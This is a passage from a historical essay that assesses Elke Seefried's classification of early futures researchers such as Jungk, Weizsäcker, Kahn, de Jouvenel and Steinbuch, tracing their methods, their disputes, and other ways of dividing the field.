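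Still, two other commissions suggest that the Centre's approach was part of the problem. The Study Group for Systems Research received over 1.1 million marks to analyse how the chancellery was organised. As Seefried recounts, it delivered ten volumes and twelve alternative models, and officials complained that they still had to choose among them. The economic research firm Prognos forecast that the economy would grow by 4.4 per cent a year for the next ten to fifteen years. The planning department criticised parts of the study but found it useful, although the oil crisis soon made the forecast obsolete. The government was thus much more willing to use forecasts, even overconfident ones, than abstract models of its own workings.

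In a 1975 paper, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, the Centre's new deputy chairman, set more modest aims. He thought futures research should prepare political decisions in the interests of the people, and that improving many lives mattered more than an "impressive demonstration of technical capacity". He kept systems analysis as one method among several. The Centre is therefore a good example of the empirical-positivist style in its first years, but a weaker one by 1975.

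### Weizsäcker's institute and the war consequences study

Weizsäcker also wanted to advise the government. In 1967 he and his circle proposed a Max Planck Institute to study living conditions in the scientific and technical world. It would do basic work on cybernetics and game theory and examine practical questions such as the world's food supply and new weapons. The research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, supported the plan but preferred to call it futures research because "peace research" sounded provocative.

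The opposition came from the chemical industry. The heads of BASF and Hoechst sat in the senate of the Max Planck Society, which had to approve the institute. They argued that the society had always supported exact sciences, and that this institute would be doing preparatory work for politicians. Seefried has no doubt that they also feared for their freedom to innovate, since the institute could have investigated the effects of chemical fertilisers, for example. Weizsäcker gave way, dropping the practical projects for the time being and cutting the planned research staff from about 60 to 15. The senate agreed in 1968, on condition that the institute took government contracts only in exceptional cases.

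The institute opened in Starnberg, near Munich. In 1971 Jürgen Habermas joined Weizsäcker as an equal co-director, and Habermas's group worked on theories of crisis in late capitalism. Weizsäcker distrusted Marxism but thought a liberal institute should make room for it.

He did complete one large practical project, begun in Hamburg with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. He recalled that Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*, with its cool accounting of acceptable losses, had prompted the project. The economist Horst Afheldt and his colleagues divided a map of West Germany into squares and used a computer model to estimate deaths, injuries, and losses of housing and industry. They simulated four kinds of war: limited local fighting, an attempt to conquer the country, an attempt to destroy it, and a war there as part of a larger one between the blocs. West Germany could not stop the attacker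 by military means in any of the four. The group concluded that the country had to prevent war because it could not expect to survive one.

The researchers then asked whether deterrence would last. They modelled anti-missile missiles and missiles with several warheads, and varied the chance of a hit from 8 to 100 per cent. They found a real danger that further armament would upset the balance. Finally, Afheldt wrote three scenarios for the world order. In the first, two superpowers shared control, but would struggle to keep the balance between them and to stop others catching up. In the second, one power dominated, which was hardly conceivable without a great war. In the third, international organisations secured peace and began disarmament.

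Seefried remarks that, given how the researchers had chosen their subject, support for Weizsäcker's views was no great surprise. This is fair, since he had for years distrusted deterrence and called for a world authority. However, the results supported his distrust of deterrence much more than his call for a world authority. Afheldt called the third scenario implausible because states would have to give up sovereignty.

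The study also strengthened the case for détente, and Weizsäcker was in touch with Brandt and Egon Bahr, who were then pursuing a new policy towards Eastern Europe. Kahn and Weizsäcker both used scenarios and computer simulation, but Kahn wanted to prepare the United States to fight a nuclear war if it had to, while Weizsäcker wanted to show that West Germany could not fight one. This difference supports Seefried's decision to separate them, but it means that she separates them by their aims as much as by their ideas of knowledge.

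### Mankind 2000 and the future workshops

Jungk wanted to reach citizens and social movements, and did not write reports for ministries. In the early 1960s he planned an exhibition in London called "A World at Peace", with visions of a better future. The exhibition never took place, but with Galtung's help the plan grew into Mankind 2000, an international network of people from both sides of the Cold War. It was partly a community of experts and partly a social movement.

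While teaching at the Technical University in Berlin, Jungk discussed with his students which futures they wanted, and he developed the future workshop from these discussions. Participants first criticise a social problem that concerns them. They then collect ideas for solving it, however unlikely, and finally examine how to put the best ones into practice. Seefried describes the procedure as a cross between brainstorming and Delphi.

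Jungk's workshops resemble Delphi in that both work in stages and feed the group's ideas back into it, but they are opposites in most other ways. Jungk brought people together so that they would influence one another, whereas Helmer kept his experts apart to prevent this. A Delphi panel produces dates and probabilities, which can be compared with what happened. A workshop is harder to evaluate because it produces proposals for its members to act on, and it may have succeeded if they go home and campaign for something.

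Jungk's practice fits his category better than the Centre's or Weizsäcker's fits theirs. This closer fit is less impressive because Seefried defines his category largely by participation.

### After The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome. It used a computer model of the world that linked population, economic output, resources and pollution. Both the method and the confidence that one could model the world and plan for it came from systems analysis. But the report argued that growth itself had become a danger, which many systems analysts of the 1960s would have found hard to accept. It therefore combined a technique typical of the empirical-positivist style with doubts about progress that were more common in the other two styles.

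Many futurists now turned from large models and the promise of control to ecology and human needs. One group at Starnberg proposed a new measure of national product that would count repairing environmental damage as a cost. Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich, who had come to Starnberg with Weizsäcker, warned that rising energy use could change the climate. The Centre Berlin merged with two other futures societies in the mid-1970s, and the new organisation put more emphasis on dialogue with the public.

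The change was slower in applied research. In *Foresight*, a history of fifty years of such work, Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024) describe a 1973 study of waste whose author built three scenarios and then concluded that the most likely future lay somewhere between them. He was still trying to predict a single future.

Delphi became less popular in most countries after harsh criticism in the mid-1970s, and RAND itself published a critical analysis of the technique. Future workshops remained in use in civil society and spatial planning through the 1980s. Japan had continued to hold regular Delphi surveys, and in the early 1990s Germany and then other countries followed its example. Cuhls and colleagues show that by then researchers were combining surveys and analysis with participatory methods.

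## Evidence from disputes: how the styles clashed and where the classification strains

In the English edition, Seefried describes "bitter rivalries and serious conflicts" among the leading futurists and attributes them to their competing styles of thought. If she is right, futurists with different styles should have disagreed about what can be known of the future and what that knowledge is for, while those who shared a style should mostly have agreed. Some of the quarrels fit this pattern, but others had more to do with money or party politics, and a few were between people she puts in the same group.

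### Who would steer Futuribles

De Jouvenel and the Ford Foundation had different aims for Futuribles from the start. In the autumn of 1960, Waldemar Nielsen of the foundation sketched a programme on Europe's political future over the next ten years, covering constitutions, individual freedom, new weapons and the effects of prosperity. De Jouvenel replied that they first had to work out how to study the future, and that extending present trends would not be enough. The foundation gave him 15,000 dollars in 1961 for an exploratory study, and half a million from 1962 for a project on strengthening democratic institutions. He hired no staff and at first ran the project alone.

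The Ford Foundation soon doubted that de Jouvenel was making progress. In 1962 Daniel Bell sent his draft on the post-industrial society to Shepard Stone, head of the foundation's international division. The draft made a strong impression, and the foundation asked Bell to advise Futuribles and give it "a greater sense of intellectual direction". De Jouvenel thought highly of Bell and agreed. Bell assured him that he did not want to change the project, then proposed commissioning Americans to write about computer-based forecasting, since researchers elsewhere often lacked the machines and the statistics. He also drew up five tasks for Futuribles, including the future organisation of science, higher education and new "intellectual techniques", which were themes of his own draft. Seefried concludes that Bell had noticed how fashionable the future was becoming and wanted to claim the "sociology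 of the future" for himself.

In 1964 Bell organised a Futuribles conference at Yale on the surmising forum, which discussed three texts from de Jouvenel's new book. Kahn, Helmer and other strategists and systems analysts attended. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann was sceptical of the whole undertaking. Helmer questioned de Jouvenel closely about method, and asked whether the forum could use intuitive knowledge and groups of experts, as Helmer's Delphi studies did. Many of the Americans were keen on a science of the future that governments could apply, which was not quite what de Jouvenel was offering.

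Bell told Stone it was a paradox that de Jouvenel lacked a "futurible" for himself. In 1966 the foundation decided not to renew the grant, which greatly disappointed de Jouvenel. It turned instead to a plan for an East-West institute for systems analysis, which opened in 1972 as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis.

An art of conjecture lost its funding and systems analysis gained some, as one would expect if the two styles were rivals. But Bell's main complaint was that the project had no clear goal, and any funder might say that of a man spending half a million dollars without staff. The typology also gets the roles slightly wrong here. De Jouvenel, the normative thinker, wanted to talk about method, while the foundation wanted to know whether democracy would survive. Bell and Helmer had also moved closer to de Jouvenel's view on the openness of the future by the time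 he lost the money.

### Whether deterrence could last

Weizsäcker had opposed reliance on nuclear deterrence since the mid-1950s. In 1955 he helped behind the scenes with the Mainau Declaration, in which Nobel laureates from Western Europe, the United States and Japan called it "self-deception" to expect a nuclear stalemate to prevent war. He disagreed with Kahn, arguing that the balance of terror was not a stable order and certainly not peace. He coined the word "Mellontik" partly to distinguish his work from Kahn's war games and the American think tanks.

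Kahn had planned in the 1950s for the failure of deterrence, but by 1967 he had more confidence in it. In *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener projected economic growth and expected the United States to stay ahead, with the Soviet Union second. They thought this would keep the world fairly stable and that the nuclear stalemate offered military security. If something threatened the balance, they thought the two superpowers should intervene "carefully". Seefried reads this as a defence of the status quo against rising powers such as China.

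The dispute never had a clear winner. The superpowers did not go to war, which fits Kahn's later view but would also fit a dangerous arrangement that happened to hold. Weizsäcker's world authority never came about.

Kahn and Weizsäcker both accepted that the future was uncertain and that forecasters had to work with probabilities, so different views of what can be known explain little of their dispute. Seefried places Kahn's scenarios in the realist school of international relations, which sees world politics as a contest of national interests. Peace researchers defined themselves against that school. The division between realists and peace researchers fits the dispute better than the three styles do, and it puts Flechtheim and Galtung on Weizsäcker's side.

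### The critics and the technocrats

Flechtheim quarrelled with Bell's circle over the word "ideology". In the late 1950s, Bell had argued that the great ideologies, Marxism above all, were exhausted. He thought modern societies were too complex and varied for a doctrine that claimed to explain everything, and that they needed a pragmatic politics combining liberty, the welfare state and rational planning. Steinbuch argued, more crudely, that ideologies belonged to an age before science and that the growth of science had ended them.

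In the 1960s Flechtheim answered both with a distinction he took from Karl Mannheim, between ideology, which justifies the existing order, and utopia, which breaks with it. By this definition, the people calling for an end to ideology were themselves ideologists. Flechtheim said they had adopted the prejudices of society's leading groups and were defending a capitalist class democracy that depended on armaments.

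Flechtheim's argument has some merit. Steinbuch presented his programme as plain rationality, although it would have given engineers like himself much more influence. But the argument is too broad, because it makes anyone who is broadly content with the present an ideologist by definition. Seefried thinks Flechtheim read Mannheim one-sidedly and was prone to ideological thinking himself. Still, this dispute fits her typology better than any of the others, because Steinbuch believed that a researcher could observe society from a distance, while Flechtheim thought that anyone who claimed to do so was taking sides.

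Jungk objected more to who funded the research. In 1962 he called for an institute for the future that would be free of military and industrial interests, unlike RAND. He later warned that if politicians alone set the goals, planning would become "technocratic" or "neo-totalitarian". He founded his own institute in Vienna in 1965, but it closed in 1968 because, by his account, the Austrian government had stopped funding it.

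When Steinbuch called in 1968 for public debate about desirable futures, he was also trying to find common ground with these critics. But he insisted that designs for the future should rest on sober, quantitative analysis, and that "far-sighted scientists" should run early-warning systems for society. Jungk could have agreed with the call for debate, but the rest of the plan left the important judgements to experts.

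The attempt failed, and in 1969 Steinbuch's disagreement with Jungk and critical students became an open conflict. Steinbuch withdrew from the futurists' networks, broke publicly with the Social Democrats and moved towards the Christian Social Union, Bavaria's conservative party. Seefried suggests that he may also have resented not becoming a minister in 1969, so his change of party is weak evidence about styles of thought.

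West German futurists also had an association, the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen (Society for Questions of the Future). Seefried discusses its founding and crisis under the heading of the "ideologisation" of West German futures research. But personal relations did not always follow the ideological lines. Jungk and the sociologist Helmut Klages, of the Centre Berlin, were colleagues in the association. Klages arranged a guest lectureship for Jungk at the Technical University in 1968, and the two taught a seminar on science fiction together.

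Members of the same group also disagreed. Bell and Kahn both forecast a post-industrial society, but Kahn did not expect academic knowledge to become much more important in it. He remarked that only the professors believed it would. He also showed none of Bell's concern about who would be left behind.

Opinions on the word "futurology" didn't follow the styles either. Flechtheim had coined it, and de Jouvenel avoided it because it suggested a science that could predict the future with certainty. Weizsäcker found it unattractive. Kahn called it an "ugly word, smacking of pseudoscience" in 1972, but by then he tolerated it because journalists had been calling him a futurologist for years.

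### People who crossed the lines

Jungk sat on the Centre Berlin's board of trustees, and Seefried thinks he may have inspired one of its projects, though she found no proof. For this project, Koelle set out in 1970 to find a "valid system of values" on which a large part of society could act. He invited readers of the Centre's journal to fill in a questionnaire several times, on the Delphi model, and to weigh goals such as education, fair incomes, the end of hunger and the enjoyment of beauty. He asked them to answer for themselves and for a "typical Western European", both for the present and the year 2000.

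In the first round, in 1971, 150 people took part. Eight per cent, the largest share for any goal, expected Western Europeans in 2000 to regard protecting the natural environment as the most important goal. Koelle had not thought to put the environment on his original list. A hundred of the 150 objected to the method or suggested improvements. The third round, in 1972, had 172 participants. They had spent an average of 18 years in education, and 16 per cent were women. They gave most weight to reducing pollution and little to material comfort.

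The respondents were hardly typical Western Europeans, and Koelle's team gradually stopped claiming that it could find one system of values for society. It hoped instead to make people more aware of how hard it is to agree on goals. The project is difficult to place in Seefried's typology because it asked citizens what they wanted, which is close to Jungk's idea of futures research, but then turned their wishes into percentages. The Delphi technique had always allowed for measuring preferences in this way, since RAND's panel on war had already rated proposals by desirability.

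Jungk liked some of the technocrats' tools. He approved of Delphi, and he wanted planners to learn cybernetics and operations research. He thought the most important kind of forecasting was normative, starting from a goal and working back to the present. One of his examples was the Apollo programme, where he said in 1971 that the future had been "made". But an American president had chosen that goal and a huge organisation of engineers had carried it out, a process very unlike a future workshop.

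Helmer moved in the other direction when he left RAND in 1968 and founded the Institute for the Future with Theodore Gordon and others. They ruled out military work and promised to publish all their results. They also planned a forum for discussing which futures were desirable, an idea Helmer had taken from de Jouvenel. Seefried still counts the institute as mainly positivist because it put computers and quantification at the centre. That seems right judging by what the institute did, although its declared aims would have suited de Jouvenel.

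Helmut Krauch is the hardest person to classify. He coordinated the Study Group for Systems Research, which also advised the West German government, and he admired the efficiency of the American think tanks. But he worried that the armed forces and industry had too much influence on American research and that citizens had almost none. In 1967 he went to Berkeley to work with C. West Churchman, a philosopher and leading figure in operations research who wanted to make planning more democratic.

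Krauch developed a procedure he called "organised conflict", in which politicians, experts and citizens debate a problem chosen in advance. An audience representing the public rates their arguments during the debate and can interrupt with questions. He tried it in Berkeley through a radio station so that listeners could join in. In systems analysis terms, the procedure was a feedback loop, and it also gave citizens a say in what scientists should study.

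Krauch belongs with Jungk if participation is the criterion, but his training and tools place him with Koelle. Seefried describes the change as one in how the group understood knowledge, and shows that the Centre Berlin followed later. Her account is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Fleck's idea that a thought style is supposed to direct what people notice in the first place. If systems analysts could adopt much of another style within a few years and keep their methods, the styles look more like separate choices about tools, aims and participants that often went together.

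### One paradigm or several?

So much borrowing raises the question of whether the founders had a common framework after all. Seefried considers this in Thomas Kuhn's terms. She thinks they did, and that one can basically speak of a scientific revolution.

Seefried concedes that futures research was an unusual case of a new paradigm. Kuhn often linked a change of paradigm to a change of generation, but futures research had no older generation to overthrow. The founders she portrays were all men, born between 1903 and 1922, who had established careers by the early 1960s. Most were outsiders in some way. Bell and Steinbuch lacked the usual German qualification for a professorship, Weizsäcker had moved between physics and philosophy, and Jungk was a journalist. She suggests that such people were looking for a way to combine knowledge across the disciplines, and that cybernetics seemed to provide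 it. This, together with their belief in accelerating change and many possible futures, gave them a shared outlook that older ideas of planning lacked.

Whether that amounts to a paradigm depends on which of Kuhn's meanings one uses. Seefried uses the broad one, a "constellation" of opinions, values and techniques. Hideg (2015), in *Paradigms in Futures Field*, quotes a narrower one, in which a paradigm consists of recognised achievements that provide "model problems and solutions" for a community. The founders had few such achievements. Delphi came closest, as Steinbuch, Jungk and de Jouvenel all took an interest in it. Seefried also says that the new paradigm assumed futures could be predicted and steered, but de Jouvenel and Weizsäcker denied that anyone could predict them in a strict sense. The founders shared a sense of urgency and a hope, but they would not have agreed on what counted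 as a good result.

Hideg, a futures researcher in Budapest, argues that the field became an independent part of the social sciences in the 1970s, with positivism as its paradigm. In her view, two new paradigms emerged after a crisis in the 1990s, one evolutionary and one critical. Seefried's evidence is a problem for this chronology, since Flechtheim proposed his futurology in 1945 and Jungk was developing workshops in the late 1960s. In the English edition, Seefried also rejects the claim that futures studies was exclusively a social-science project, because cybernetics and systems analysis drew on the natural sciences.

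### Other ways to divide the field

Seefried builds on articles by the historian Alexander Schmidt-Gernig, who emphasised cybernetics, but points out that he did not use archives and paid less attention to the normative approaches. His emphasis shows that Steinbuch, Jungk, Galtung and Weizsäcker's circle all turned to cybernetics, which her three styles tend to hide. But it cannot show how differently they understood cybernetics. Steinbuch was interested in machines that could do the work of a brain, whereas Jungk wanted planners to see how things are connected and to respond when their plans had unexpected effects.

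In 2018, the Swedish historian Jenny Andersson distinguished between treating the future as an object of control and as an object of imagination. This distinction fits the conflict of 1969 very well, and it keeps attention on power, which can be lost in a classification by theories of knowledge. It fits de Jouvenel less well, because he wanted governments to act earlier and more wisely but did not think they could control what followed. It also fits Kahn poorly, because he wanted war planners to imagine unlikely events so that the United States would be in control if they happened.

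Hideg reports that the futurist Sohail Inayatullah distinguished three approaches in 1990: predictive or empirical, cultural or interpretative, and critical or post-structural. Only the empirical approach closely matches one of Seefried's three styles. An interpretative researcher asks what the future means to people in different cultures, while de Jouvenel and Weizsäcker sought an order that would be good for human beings in general. A post-structural critic asks how ideas such as "progress" or "humanity" came to seem natural and whom they serve, whereas Flechtheim believed in progress, humanity and objective truth. Inayatullah's scheme therefore makes room for doubts about Western assumptions that Seefried's typology of the founders does not capture, but it has no obvious place for a liberal philosopher who wants to advise parliament.

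The insiders also competed with one another. Hideg recounts that Richard Slaughter saw the real breakthrough in the critical futures studies he had started, while Mika Mannermaa saw it in evolutionary research. In 2004 Slaughter proposed "integral futures" to end the competition, but people then argued about what the term meant. As a historian, Seefried has less at stake in such a contest, which is a good reason to prefer her categories for the 1960s.

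Some of the founders had a simpler scheme, which classified kinds of work rather than people. Georg Picht, a philosopher in Weizsäcker's circle, spoke of prognosis, planning and utopia. Flechtheim's division into forecasting, planning and a philosophy of the future was much the same, and Seefried finds a similar trio in Jungk. This scheme doesn't explain why Jungk and Steinbuch fell out, but it can accommodate Krauch, as well as Jungk's admiration for the Moon landing, because one person can do more than one kind of work.
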